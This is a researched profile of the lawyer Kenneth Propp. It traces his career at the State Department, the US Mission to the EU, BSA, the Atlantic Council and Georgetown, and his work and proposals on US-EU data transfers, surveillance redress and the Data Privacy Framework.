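# Kenneth Propp: career and public views, from State Department lawyer to Atlantic Council fellow

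## Who is Kenneth Propp, and what posts has he held?

Kenneth Propp is an American lawyer who negotiated with the European Union for the US government and now writes, teaches and advises companies on EU digital law. He worked in the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser, and from 2011 to 2015 he was legal counselor at the US Mission to the EU in Brussels. He is now a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and an adjunct professor at Georgetown University Law Center. Much of his writing concerns when European law allows personal data to be transferred to the United States and what American authorities and companies may do with it there.

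Propp is worth reading mainly for his experience of the negotiations. His book chapter *Negotiating with the European Union* is a short guide to the EU as a negotiating counterpart. He complains that Washington does not systematically teach its own negotiators how the EU works. The Europeans have difficulty with the Americans too, and an EU veteran once admitted to him that the European Commission had begun holding mock sessions to prepare its officials for them. Propp is not neutral, though, since he represented the United States, later worked for the software industry, and now has companies as clients.

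### The career in order

Georgetown Law publishes the fullest biography of Kenneth Propp. The table combines it with shorter biographies from other institutions and the dates of his articles.

| Years | Post or degree | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| No year published | Bachelor's degree | Amherst College |
| No year published | JD, the standard American law degree | Harvard Law School |
| Before 2011; no starting year published | Career attorney | Office of the Legal Adviser, State Department |
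| No years published | Legal adviser | US embassy in Germany |
| 2011–2015 | Legal counselor | US Mission to the EU, Brussels |
| 2016–2018 | Director of trade policy | BSA \| The Software Alliance |
| By June 2020 | Nonresident senior fellow | Atlantic Council |
| By June 2020 | Teacher of EU law, now adjunct professor | Georgetown University Law Center |
| 2020 | Senior fellow | Progressive Policy Institute |
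| By July 2020 | Contributor | Lawfare |
| About 2021 | Senior fellow | Cross-Border Data Forum |

Propp's biographies give no year for either of his degrees, his entry into the State Department or his posting to Germany. The city of that posting is also uncertain, because the US embassy moved from Bonn to Berlin in 1999. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, he negotiated US-EU agreements on subjects that included mutual legal assistance, the system by which prosecutors in one country obtain evidence from another. The two sides completed that agreement in 2003, so he had probably joined the State Department by then.

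The starting dates of his later posts are easier to narrow down. The Atlantic Council published his article "Waving the flag of digital sovereignty" on December 11, 2019. Six months later he and Frances Burwell, a distinguished fellow at the Council, wrote the issue brief *The European Union and the Search for Digital Sovereignty* (2020), whose author note lists both his fellowship and his Georgetown teaching. BSA's short staff biography of him mentions no teaching, which suggests that he began at Georgetown after 2018, but it could easily have left out a part-time job.

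### Government lawyer

The Legal Adviser, who heads the Office of the Legal Adviser, is a political appointee whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The career attorneys who work under the Legal Adviser are civil servants who stay when administrations change. They advise the department's diplomats on international law, help draft agreements and join the teams that negotiate them.

In his chapter, Propp gives an example of the questions such lawyers handle: whether the EU could sign treaties. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials in Washington and Brussels discussed agreements on extradition and legal assistance, but the EU did not yet have formal legal personality, the status that allows a body to hold rights and duties under international law. Lawyers for the Council, which represents the EU's member governments, pointed to agreements the EU had already signed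 with the successor states of Yugoslavia. The State Department's treaty lawyers accepted these as evidence that the EU could act as a treaty partner. Propp leaves himself out of this account, as he habitually does, so his own part in events is hard to trace.

Propp's post in Brussels was at the US Mission to the EU, which deals with the Union's institutions rather than a single host country and is separate from the American embassy to Belgium. A legal counselor there follows European laws as they take shape, reports on them to Washington, and explains American law and American objections to European officials. According to his Atlantic Council biography, Propp led US government engagement on privacy law and digital regulation and advised on trade negotiations. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes his role more narrowly, saying he led "local engagement" with the EU, including on the General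 Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and on the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. The narrower description is probably more accurate, since departments in Washington also send their own negotiators to talks of this kind.

The institutions also differ on what he specialised in before Brussels. The Atlantic Council and Georgetown list international criminal law and international trade and investment law. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists law enforcement and intelligence, and economic and business matters, in its *Kenneth Propp*. The Sedona Conference's *Kenneth Propp* repeats the IAPP's wording, so it adds no independent support. BSA's *Director, Policy*, which is probably the oldest version because it dates from his time on its staff, pairs trade and investment with law enforcement and intelligence.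 These all seem to describe the same work. The only real difference is "intelligence", which covers more than criminal law and is relevant to his later writing about surveillance. His rank also varies, from "career senior attorney" to "senior counsel", with no sign that these were separate jobs.

### The software industry and private clients

BSA | The Software Alliance is a trade association of major software companies and lobbies governments on their behalf. In *International Internet Policy Priorities*, a 2018 filing to the US Commerce Department, it called itself the leading advocate for the global software industry and put the industry's contribution to the American economy at more than $1.1 trillion.

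Propp's job was to develop policy positions with BSA's member companies on trade, data flows, privacy and security, and to argue for them. He wrote for BSA's blog about a government hearing on the renegotiation of the North American Free Trade Agreement. BSA's *US: Kenneth Propp Testifies at USTR on Special 301* (2018) records that he testified on March 8, 2018, before the Office of the US Trade Representative on Special 301, the office's yearly review of how well other countries protect intellectual property. His testimony also covered cross-border data flows and barriers that keep companies out of foreign markets. Georgetown and several others give his title as director of trade policy, but BSA itself used "Director, Policy" and "Policy Director", so "director of trade policy" may describe his field more than his formal position.

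Propp still advises companies on transatlantic digital policy, according to his Lawfare contributor page. Georgetown specifies that they are technology companies. Neither source names a client or gives a starting date, so readers know he has a general commercial interest in the subject but cannot check whether a particular article concerns a client's business.

It is hard to say how much this should count against his arguments. Software companies want data to cross borders with few obstacles, and he often argues for arrangements that would allow this. But he spent years negotiating data transfers for the government before any company paid him to work on them, and his views may well come from that work.

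### Think tanks and Lawfare

A nonresident fellow publishes and speaks under a think tank's name without having a full-time staff job there, and normally earns a living elsewhere. Many also teach part-time. The Russia specialist Brian Whitmore too was an adjunct when the Atlantic Council appointed him to the same rank, according to the University of Texas at Arlington's *Whitmore named fellow at Atlantic Council's Eurasia Center* (2020).

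Propp belongs to the Council's Europe Center, and in 2020 he belonged to its Future Europe Initiative. The Council is nonpartisan, but the center advocates partnership between the United States and the EU. His main work there is a series of reports with Burwell on "digital sovereignty", the idea that Europe should depend less on foreign technology and set its own rules for it. They published on the subject in 2020 and 2022, and again in *Digital sovereignty* (Burwell and Propp, 2026). The 2020 brief thanks Google for supporting the Future Europe Initiative. It also states that its authors alone are responsible for the analysis and that donors do not determine the conclusions. Google's support is relevant because it is one of the companies that EU digital rules affect most, but the acknowledgement is not evidence that the money changed the text.

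His other affiliations are more limited. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Kenneth Propp* lists two publications, one on data transfers and one on a digital trade agenda for the next US administration, dated June 30 and July 1, 2020. The institute still lists him as a senior fellow, but the biography in his 2026 report omits the post. By April 2020 he was also writing for the Cross-Border Data Forum, which publishes work on how data, including evidence for criminal cases, moves between legal systems. His title there is senior fellow according to the forum and senior research fellow according to Georgetown.

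Much of his shorter work appears in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. In August 2020 he and the law professor Peter Swire published a post there proposing a way for Europeans to complain about American surveillance. It won a 2021 award from the Future of Privacy Forum for papers useful to policymakers. Georgetown and a conference biography, *Kenneth Propp*, describe him as a contributing editor of Lawfare, but Lawfare's own page gives him no editorial title. He may have previously held the title, or it may be an honorary one that Lawfare omits. Lawfare is the better authority on his present status.

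### What he teaches: the EU's institutions and its privacy law

An adjunct professor teaches part-time, usually one course, alongside other professional work. Georgetown's course catalogue, *International and Comparative Legal Studies*, includes a two-credit seminar called "European Union Law: Foundations and International Reach". The entry lists no instructor by name, but Propp probably teaches it, because the subject closely matches his title and interests. He may teach it with a colleague, since the description refers to "instructors".

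The seminar begins with the EU's legal structure and how the Union differs from a federal state and from an ordinary international organisation. It then covers the courts, fundamental rights, the single market and competition law. The second half deals with sanctions, trade and foreign investment, with several classes on data protection and the regulation of large online platforms. Students write a legal research memorandum to a professional standard.

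Four institutions matter for almost everything Propp writes about.

- The European Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws, checks that member states apply them, and usually negotiates international agreements.
- The Council brings together ministers from the member states. It adopts laws jointly with the Parliament, gives the Commission its instructions for a negotiation, and concludes the agreement at the end. The European Council, where heads of state or government meet, is a separate body that sets general direction.
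- The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect directly, votes on legislation. Since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, many international agreements also need its consent.
- The Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, is the EU's highest court. It can annul agreements and decisions, and it must give an opinion on a draft agreement if an EU institution or a member state asks for one.

The Parliament and the Court make the EU an unusual negotiating partner, and Propp's chapter contrasts it sharply with Washington. The State Department classes more than 90 percent of US international agreements as executive agreements, which the president can conclude without a Senate vote. American courts nearly always decline to review such matters. An EU negotiator has much less freedom, because any concession may lead the Parliament to refuse consent or the Court to demand changes.

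The GDPR has applied since May 2018, when it replaced a 1995 directive. It requires anyone who handles personal data to have a legal ground for doing so. It also gives people rights over their data, such as the right to see it and in some cases to have it erased, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A company with no office in the EU must still comply if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour. According to the 2020 Atlantic Council brief, many global companies chose to apply the GDPR to all their operations rather than abandon the European market.

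The same law restricts sending personal data out of the EU, so that companies can't escape its protections by moving the data abroad. The simplest lawful route is an adequacy decision, a finding by the Commission that a foreign country's protection of personal data is essentially equivalent to the EU's, even if its rules don't copy the GDPR. The Commission looks at the country's privacy law, its independent supervision, and how far public authorities can access the data. Data can then flow to that country without further authorisation. Without an adequacy decision, a company generally has to rely on other safeguards, most often standard contract terms that the Commission has approved, and must judge for itself whether they will work in the country receiving the data.

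The Commission has never made such a finding for the United States as a whole, but it has approved particular arrangements, each based on American promises about how companies or agencies will treat the data. An early one, in 2004, covered airline passengers' booking details. The current one for commercial data is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework.

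## What did he work on as a government lawyer?

As a State Department lawyer, Kenneth Propp worked on agreements that let American and European authorities exchange suspects, evidence and personal data. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits him with negotiating US-EU agreements on mutual legal assistance, airline passenger records and financial transactions. It gives no dates and does not describe his role, so it is unclear which of the three negotiations over passenger records he worked on. His chapter *Negotiating with the European Union* covers the same agreements, but it describes what "the United States" or "Washington" did rather than his own part. Official documents support most of the chapter's account, although he gets a couple of details wrong.

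The best evidence of Propp's own role concerns the agreements on extradition and mutual legal assistance that the United States and the EU signed in June 2003. As a member of the Office of the Legal Adviser, Propp (2004) presented them in *Agreements on Extradition and Mutual Legal Assistance*, published in International Legal Materials, a journal of treaties and other legal documents. This fits the forum's biography, though officials also write about agreements they did not negotiate. According to Swartz, in *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Bruce Swartz Delivers Testimony Before Senate Committee* (2008), the State and Justice Departments negotiated together, and the Treasury and two regulators helped with some articles, so Propp would have been one of many people involved.

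### The 2003 agreements

Before September 11, 2001, the United States dealt with extradition and criminal evidence through treaties with individual European countries. After the attacks, officials from the EU's Council suggested an agreement on counter-terrorism, and the talks moved on to extradition and legal assistance. Propp recalls in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Contextualizing an EU-US E-Evidence Accord* (2021) that Washington's first reaction was "bafflement". The EU had no prosecutors or investigators of its own, and the United States already had treaties with the countries where its prosecutors usually needed evidence.

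American officials soon saw an advantage in a single negotiation, because U.S. treaties with member states were often old or missing. Swartz told the Senate that the extradition treaties with Slovenia and Portugal dated from 1901 and 1908. Seven member states had no legal assistance treaty with the United States. But other treaties were modern, and American negotiators did not want a compromise among all the member states to weaken them. They therefore drafted the extradition agreement to replace outdated provisions, add missing ones and leave better ones alone.

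The EU's treaties did not expressly give it the power to make such agreements. Washington accepted the Council's argument that the power was implied, under a doctrine the Court of Justice had established in 1971. It was less willing to rely on EU law to change its existing treaties with member states. European negotiators argued that a member state's approval of the EU agreement was enough to change that state's treaty with the United States. The Americans insisted that each state also sign a bilateral instrument, a short agreement on how the new terms would apply to its treaty.

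Susan Biniaz, then a deputy legal adviser at the State Department, explained the reasons for these instruments to senators in *Extradition and Mutual Legal Assistance Agreements with the European Union* (2008). She said they gave each country's direct consent under international law and helped to ensure that lawyers and judges would apply the changes. Propp gives essentially the same reasons in his chapter, so this part of his account does not depend on his memory alone.

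His count of the instruments needs correcting. He writes that the United States concluded 56 with 28 member states, and that all of them needed approval before the package could take effect in 2010. Biniaz counted 54, two for each of the 27 members. Croatia, the 28th, joined the EU only in 2013, and Propp himself had written "twenty-seven" in his 2021 article. Two instruments with Croatia would bring the total to 56, so he probably attached a later total to the earlier date. The American demand took a long time to meet. Nearly five years after the signing, five member states had still not completed their procedures.

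The agreements changed several things for prosecutors.

| Subject | Earlier position | Under the 2003 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes that allow extradition | The oldest treaties listed them one by one, leaving out newer crimes such as cybercrime | Any offence that carries a maximum sentence of more than a year in both countries |
| Competing requests for one suspect | EU states could have decided to favour each other's requests | The state holding the suspect must weigh all relevant factors |
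| Death penalty | Only some treaties let a European state refuse extradition on this ground | Any member state may refuse if the charge could carry a death sentence |
| Bank accounts | Prosecutors could request records, but had no treaty procedure for finding unknown accounts | They can ask for a search, for example by name and date of birth |
| Distant witnesses | Some member states could not authorise a video link to the United States | Witnesses can testify by video |

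The rule on competing requests mattered to the United States because many EU countries do not extradite their own citizens. If a suspect's home country could always claim him first, even on a lesser charge, American prosecutors might never get him. The death penalty rule was Europe's main gain, although Propp notes that the legal scholar Valsamis Mitsilegas questioned how complete it was.

### When Washington bypassed Brussels

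Five years after signing these agreements, the United States took the opposite approach to police data. American law requires countries whose citizens can visit without a visa to sign an agreement on "preventing and combating serious crime". US border agencies can then check a traveller's fingerprints against the other country's database. If there is a match, the other country may send more information about suspected terrorism or serious crime, and US officers can refuse entry or make an arrest.

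In 2008 Germany and other member states wanted the European Commission to negotiate one agreement for all of them. The US Department of Homeland Security preferred to negotiate with each country separately, because member states rather than the EU controlled visas and fingerprint databases, and because it expected separate deals to stay closer to its own draft text. The Commission objected strongly. American officials responded by reminding governments that they could lose visa-free travel without an agreement. The Czech Republic signed in November 2008, and the other EU countries in the visa waiver program eventually signed too.

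Propp concludes from these cases that a foreign government must first find out whether the power to negotiate an agreement lies with the EU, its members, or both. He presents this division of power mainly as a frustration for American negotiators. But his own example shows that it can help them, since a single government worried about its citizens' visas has less bargaining power than the whole EU. He admits as much when he describes Washington as "successfully inviting member states to defy Brussels".

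But the tactic did not free the United States from European privacy standards. In a review of the *Guide to U.S. Practice on Global Sharing of Personal Information*, Propp (2012) observed that these bilateral agreements borrowed many provisions from Prüm, a European agreement on police cooperation. The United States has also proposed the older combination of an EU agreement and bilateral ones again for talks on electronic evidence, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

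### Passenger records

A passenger name record (PNR) contains what a traveller gives an airline when booking, such as an address, telephone number and card number. It can also include a meal choice that suggests the traveller's religion. After the 2001 attacks, Congress required airlines to give American border officials these records for every flight to or from the United States. The requirement came from the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, as *Avoiding the Next Transatlantic Security Crisis* (Propp, 2021) states, though Propp's chapter attributes it to the PATRIOT Act.

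The requirement put airlines in a difficult position because European law barred them from sending the data without a legal basis. The United States first argued that anyone who bought a ticket had implicitly consented to the transfer. The EU rejected this, and in 2004 the two sides reached a deal. The United States promised specific protections for the data, and the Commission issued an adequacy decision that accepted them.

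The European Parliament challenged the deal, and the Court of Justice annulled it in May 2006 because the Commission had used the wrong legal power. The Commission had relied on its authority over the EU's internal market, since airlines collect booking data for commercial reasons. But the agreement concerned the use of that data for public security, which the EU's privacy directive did not cover. The Court did not decide whether the protections were good enough. American officials were dismayed to learn that the Commission had lacked the authority to make the deal.

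The Council then gave the job to its presidency, the member state chairing its meetings, which quickly concluded a largely similar agreement in 2007. The Parliament continued to object to the privacy terms, so the EU applied the agreement only provisionally and later persuaded Washington to revise it. Officials initialled the third agreement on November 17, 2011, and signed it on December 14, and the Parliament approved it on April 19, 2012, according to the US Mission to the EU's *Data Privacy and Protection*. Propp moved to Brussels in 2011, so he could have worked on it from Washington, Brussels or both.

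The 2012 agreement allows American authorities to use the records mainly against terrorism and serious transnational crime. After six months they must mask the traveller's identity, and they can restore it only for a specific law enforcement operation. Propp writes that the United States "fought hard" to use sensitive details such as meal choices. American negotiators also wanted to keep records on all travellers, including people under no suspicion, for many years. The agreement lets the authorities keep the data for five years in an active database and then for at least ten in a dormant one.

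The argument for keeping so much passenger data is that a record may become useful only long after the flight. Propp's best example is Faisal Shahzad, who tried to explode a car bomb in Times Square in 2010. Shahzad hid his identity when he bought the car, but the telephone number he gave the seller matched one in data from a flight he had taken years earlier. Propp acknowledges that no systematic information exists on how often passenger records stop attacks or solve crimes. A few successes show that the data can help, but not that governments need to keep everyone's records for so long.

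### Bank transfers and the Parliament's refusal

The Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP) uses messages from SWIFT, a company in Belgium that carries most messages between banks about international payments. The US Treasury searches them for links to terrorism. Late in 2009 the Council agreed to let the Treasury have SWIFT data stored in the EU, and tried to complete the agreement days before the Lisbon Treaty gave the Parliament power over such deals. Members of the Parliament saw this as an attempt to get around them. Early in 2010 they refused consent, their first use of the new power.

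The Commission and the United States agreed on a revised text later that year, and the Parliament accepted it. Europol, the EU's police agency, now reviews every Treasury request to check that it concerns terrorism. The EU promised to ensure that SWIFT complies, and the Treasury agreed to run searches for European authorities. Propp reports that in one three-year period more than 40 percent of the searches were for EU countries or Europol. This is good evidence that European police find the program useful, but weaker evidence that the privacy protections work. In March 2014 the Parliament called for suspending the agreement after reports that American intelligence had obtained SWIFT data outside it.

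Propp concludes that a deal with the EU's negotiators is only provisional until the Parliament consents. He tends to describe the Parliament as an obstacle, but its refusal in 2010 benefited Europeans worried about their data because it led to Europol's review, which was not in the rejected agreement.

The Court of Justice can find fault with an agreement even after the Parliament has consented to it. In 2017 the court ruled that a draft passenger-data agreement with Canada violated EU fundamental rights. The court barred the transfer of some sensitive data and required Canada to delete most passengers' records after their trips. Four years later the Commission conceded that the agreement with the United States, which the Parliament had already approved, was "not fully in line" with the ruling. Propp expected that the two sides would eventually have to renegotiate it.

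He thinks the judges gave too little weight to the experience of security officials, who argued that links to terrorist networks may take years to emerge. The Court was more concerned that a foreign government would hold detailed records on innocent people for a decade or longer. Better evidence on how often old records help would only narrow this disagreement.

### Brussels, 2011–2015

When Propp arrived at the US Mission, the Commission was preparing the proposal that became the GDPR. American lobbying began before the Commission published the proposal in January 2012. In December 2011, senior Commerce Department officials telephoned the Commission about a leaked draft, according to *US lobbying against draft Data Protection Regulation* (2011) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Commission then removed an article that would have obstructed American surveillance requests. Statewatch's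 *EU-USA*, citing the Financial Times, attributes the deletion to US pressure.

The Mission also argued against the proposal in public. In December 2012 the ambassador, William Kennard, said in a speech that companies would need people's explicit consent in every case. Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible, wrote to correct him. Access Now's *FOIA documents reveal intensity of US lobbying against the DPR* explains that consent was only one of six legal grounds for using data.

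Access Now, a digital rights organisation, later obtained a Commerce Department email about the Mission's private contacts. According to its *Big brother's little helper inside the European Commission*, the email indicated that another commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, or her staff had advised the Mission on when to release an American lobbying paper. Techdirt's *Newly Released Emails Raise Questions Of Whether EU Politicians Sold Out* (2014) reports that Malmström told the Parliament she "totally" rejected the allegations. None of these accounts names Propp or connects him with Kennard's speech or Malmström's staff, but he led the Mission's work on privacy, so he probably helped prepare its arguments about the GDPR.

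Propp's 2012 review of a book by John Kropf, a former privacy official at the Department of Homeland Security, is better evidence of his own views. He published it in International Data Privacy Law while serving in Brussels. Propp agreed with Kropf that American and European privacy rules have much in common and that both draw on principles an American government committee devised in 1973. He complained that Kropf said too little about the political fight over passenger records and about what redress people should have when a government misuses their data. Propp said the views were his own, but the emphasis on common ground was also useful to his employer, since some Europeans were calling the United States a "Wild West" of privacy.

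That argument became much harder to make in June 2013, when newspapers began reporting on secret documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency. The documents described surveillance on a scale that shocked European governments. In *Privacy Wars*, Propp (2020) recalls that EU officials were "chagrined — and a little flattered" to learn that the agency had intercepted their internal conversations. German newspapers reported that it had tapped Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. Propp also quotes Anthony Gardner, who wrote that the affair seemed to have poisoned "the entire well of US-EU relations". Gardner became US ambassador to the EU only in March 2014, according to the Brunswick Group's *Anthony Gardner*, so he experienced the aftermath more than the first shock. In this passage, Propp describes the political damage rather than his own work.

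The disclosures strengthened the case for a strict GDPR. By September 2013 Reding was citing American surveillance as a reason for tougher rules, according to Hunton's *Commissioner Reding Comments on EU General Data Protection Regulation Negotiations*. In November the European Commission's *Rebuilding Trust in EU-US Data Flows* (2013) said that the affair had damaged trust in the partnership and that the two sides needed to restore it.

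Negotiations nevertheless continued on the "umbrella" agreement, which sets common privacy rules for data that police and prosecutors exchange. The two sides began talks in March 2011, according to the ruling in *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. United States Department of Justice*, and had held 15 rounds by the end of 2013, according to JD Supra's *International Privacy*. They signed the agreement in June 2016. It adds protections to other agreements, including those on passenger records and bank transfers, but does not itself authorise any data transfers. Its most important provision gives Europeans the right to sue in US courts over the handling of their data. This was a notable concession, because Congress had to amend the Privacy Act to allow it and, by Propp's own account, the US government avoids agreements that require new legislation. The American Academy in Berlin credits Gardner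 with helping to bring about the change. Most of the talks took place during Propp's posting, but his biographies do not mention them.

Georgetown Law and the Atlantic Council both mention the negotiations over a planned Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, which opened in 2013 and never produced an agreement. Georgetown Law says he "participated in" US-EU trade talks, while the Atlantic Council says he "advised on" them. A lawyer at the Mission could have done both, but neither institution identifies a chapter or proposal he worked on.

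The Cross-Border Data Forum says Propp worked on the Privacy Shield negotiations. It probably means the earlier talks on strengthening Safe Harbor, the arrangement for commercial data that the Privacy Shield replaced. American and European officials had been holding those talks since the Snowden disclosures, and Propp was in Brussels for most of them. The Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015, and if Propp stayed until the last weeks of that year, he may also have worked on the first response to the judgment. His posting as legal counselor ended before negotiators announced the Privacy Shield in February 2016. An official's message in MuckRock's *U.S. Safe Harbor negotiating team communications about NSA surveillance* shows that Commerce Department staff were still travelling to Brussels for two-week rounds of talks in 2016.

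## What has he proposed for personal data sent from Europe to the United States?

Kenneth Propp's main proposal is a two-stage complaints procedure for Europeans who suspect American intelligence agencies of misusing their data. An official inside the US government would investigate, and a federal judge would check the result. He and Peter Swire published the idea in August 2020, a month after the Court of Justice had struck down a second transatlantic data arrangement in five years. In 2022 the US government created a similar procedure, but placed the second stage inside the Justice Department instead of a federal court. This avoided a serious obstacle in American law, but left the procedure dependent on an order that a president can revoke.

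### The Schrems judgments

From 2000, American companies could receive personal data from Europe by signing up to a set of privacy principles called Safe Harbor. They were excused from those principles whenever a US national security agency demanded data. After the Snowden disclosures, the Austrian activist Max Schrems challenged Facebook's transfers of his data to the United States. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled in his favour, holding that giving the US National Security Agency (NSA) general access to the content of people's communications violated the essence of the right to private life. It also objected that Europeans had no effective redress, meaning a way to complain about unlawful surveillance and obtain a binding remedy.

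The two governments replaced Safe Harbor with the Privacy Shield in 2016. The United States made a senior State Department official the "ombudsperson" for European complaints about surveillance, but refused to accept new limits on its surveillance powers. More than 5,300 companies joined the Privacy Shield. On July 16, 2020, in *Schrems II*, the Court struck it down too. The Court found American surveillance disproportionate in scale and the ombudsperson inadequate, because the official belonged to the executive branch and could not give intelligence agencies binding orders.

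Propp thinks the Court held the United States to an idealised standard. He and Swire point out in *After Schrems II* (2020) that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so European intelligence services need not meet the same test. Christopher Docksey, an honorary director general of the EU's data protection supervisor, disagrees. He argues in *Schrems II and Individual Redress* (2020) that the exemption covers only what intelligence agencies do themselves. EU law still applies when they obtain data that companies collected for commercial purposes, as the Court confirmed in October 2020 in cases about British, French and Belgian surveillance. This answers much of the charge of double standards, although EU law still does not apply when an agency taps a cable itself.

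### What he asked Congress to do

In *Privacy Wars*, a paper the Progressive Policy Institute published about two weeks before *Schrems II*, Propp recommended changes that Congress could make if the Court ruled against the United States. Congress could make the ombudsperson independent and give the office its own investigative powers. It could also give the job to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small agency that reviews counter-terrorism programs.

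He also wanted Congress to write some existing limits on surveillance into statute. President Obama had issued a directive that gave foreigners partial privacy protection and restricted bulk collection, but any later president could cancel it. Congressman Eric Swalwell had proposed legislating such protections in 2018, without success. Propp doubted that Congress would go much further, for example by changing how the agencies select data from bulk collection.

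His last recommendation was a general US privacy law, which he thought would persuade Europeans that the two systems were broadly alike. Of his recommendations, this would have done the least to address the Court's objections, because they concerned intelligence agencies and such a law mainly governs companies.

### The proposal with Swire

Swire had served on the group that reviewed American intelligence practices for Obama after the Snowden disclosures. He and Propp dealt only with redress, not with the scale of surveillance.

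Propp and Swire first considered who should investigate complaints. They tentatively preferred the intelligence agencies' own privacy and civil liberties officers, who already handle complaints and can see classified databases. Propp had favoured the Oversight Board in June, but it could examine only counter-terrorism programs, not individual complaints, and had sometimes had too few members to operate. An officer would check whether the agency had followed US law, including court orders on whom it could target. The complainant would learn only that there had been no violation, or that the agency had corrected any violation.

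The case would then go to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court whose federal judges have life tenure and already oversee some surveillance programs. Complainants would not know what the officer had found, so they could not sensibly decide whether to appeal. Propp and Swire therefore suggested making the appeal automatic, with a security-cleared lawyer to argue for the complainant's rights. The judge could order the agency to delete data or investigate further. Americans could also complain.

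The hardest problem was standing, the rule that a person must show a concrete injury before suing in a US federal court. People rarely know that an intelligence agency has watched them, so they can rarely show an injury. Propp and Swire modeled their solution on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government documents and challenge a refusal in court without proving harm. Under their proposal, Congress would require agencies to investigate each complaint. A judge would decide whether the agency had done so properly, so the complainant would not have to prove the surveillance.

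Docksey called the proposal a valuable framework, and it later won the Future of Privacy Forum's award, but he thought it blurred distinctions that matter in EU law. A data protection officer works inside the organisation that holds the data, an independent regulator supervises it from outside, and a court provides a legal remedy. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires both the regulator and the court. Docksey compared the American privacy officers to data protection officers, and argued that adding a court would still leave the system without an independent regulator.

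He suggested giving the agencies' inspectors general the power to issue binding orders, though he admitted that presidents can easily remove them. Alternatively, he suggested, Congress could turn the Oversight Board into a body that hears complaints. He also argued that the body providing a remedy might not have to be a court in the strict sense, as long as it was independent and its decisions were binding. The United States later relied on much the same argument.

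### The same complaint under three systems

In *EU/US Adequacy Negotiations and the Redress Challenge* (2022), Propp, Swire and Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, proposed that the US government create an independent redress body without a statute, by combining a presidential order with a binding Justice Department regulation. They explored this route because the US Supreme Court had made privacy suits harder in June 2021, when it held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* that a right to sue created by Congress does not by itself amount to an injury. On October 7, 2022, President Biden issued such an order, and the Justice Department issued a regulation creating the Data Protection Review Court.

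Suppose a woman in Lyon suspects that the NSA has her emails. Under the Privacy Shield, she complains to the ombudsperson, who asks the intelligence agencies to investigate and then tells her either that there was no violation or that they have corrected it. The ombudsperson cannot force the NSA to delete the emails, and the woman cannot appeal to a court.

Under the Propp-Swire proposal, a privacy officer would investigate a European's complaint and give her a brief answer. Her case would then go automatically to a judge. If the officer had missed that the NSA kept her emails unlawfully, the judge could order them deleted.

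Under the 2022 order, the Civil Liberties Protection Officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence first investigates a European's complaint. The complainant can then ask the Data Protection Review Court to examine her case, and she does not have to prove that she was under surveillance. The court's judges can obtain information from the agencies and order the NSA to delete her emails. She receives a standard reply stating that either the review found no violation or the judges ordered a remedy. The reply does not confirm whether the NSA ever had her data.

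The order therefore has the same basic design as the 2020 proposal, with an internal investigation followed by a binding, independent review. But the woman has to request the review herself, and its judges serve renewable four-year terms instead of holding office for life. The order also requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, an issue that Propp and Swire had left aside.

In an October 2022 article for the IAPP, Propp, Swire and Christakis wrote that the new system was consistent with their articles from earlier that year. Officials may have arrived at it independently, since anyone designing such a body faced the same rules on standing. The three also wrote that nobody had devised a statute that would bring these complaints into federal court and satisfy both legal systems. That judgment applies to Propp and Swire's 2020 proposal, which they did not mention.

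### His assessment of the review court

Propp and his co-authors concluded that the review court could meet the EU's requirements for independence and binding powers. The attorney general appoints at least six judges, none of whom may have worked for the executive branch in the previous two years. The attorney general cannot supervise their daily work and can remove them only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity.

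The main legal support for the proposal is *United States v. Nixon*, the 1974 Supreme Court decision on the Watergate tapes. The Court held that a regulation protecting the special prosecutor's independence bound the whole executive branch while it remained in force. The government would have to follow a public procedure to repeal the review court's regulation, and the European Commission could make its adequacy decision depend on that regulation staying in force.

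The argument is good but limited, because *Nixon* prevents the government from ignoring its own regulation but not from repealing it. The main protection against repeal is political, because the United States would risk losing the data transfers. Propp had recommended statutory limits in June 2020 because executive directives are easy to undo. In 2022 he and his co-authors left open the possibility of Congress later writing the review court into law, though they saw constitutional difficulties.

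### The Data Privacy Framework in late 2026

The Commission accepted the American changes in July 2023 and adopted an adequacy decision for the new arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the decision. The court dismissed his case on September 3, 2025, ruling on the law as it stood in 2023.

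Propp told the IAPP that the judgment was "impressively detailed". He pointed out that the judges had required "essential equivalence" to EU law rather than a nearly identical standard. They had also considered rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, which gives governments more discretion over surveillance. Both choices helped the United States, and the Court of Justice may reject either.

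Latombe appealed in October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds. He disputes that the review court's judges are independent and argues that a body created by the executive is not a tribunal "established by law". He also objects that US agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation and that the president can secretly change the purposes of that collection.

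In a webinar that November, Christakis predicted that the Court of Justice would reject the appeal because the framework affects Latombe no differently from millions of others. Propp thought the judges would be "eager to take on the merits", but aware that they might cause another crisis. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Future of the EU-U.S. DPF* (2025), he also warned that the review court's independence "may become untenable" if the US Supreme Court adopted a strong form of the "unitary executive" theory, which holds that the president must control everyone who exercises executive power.

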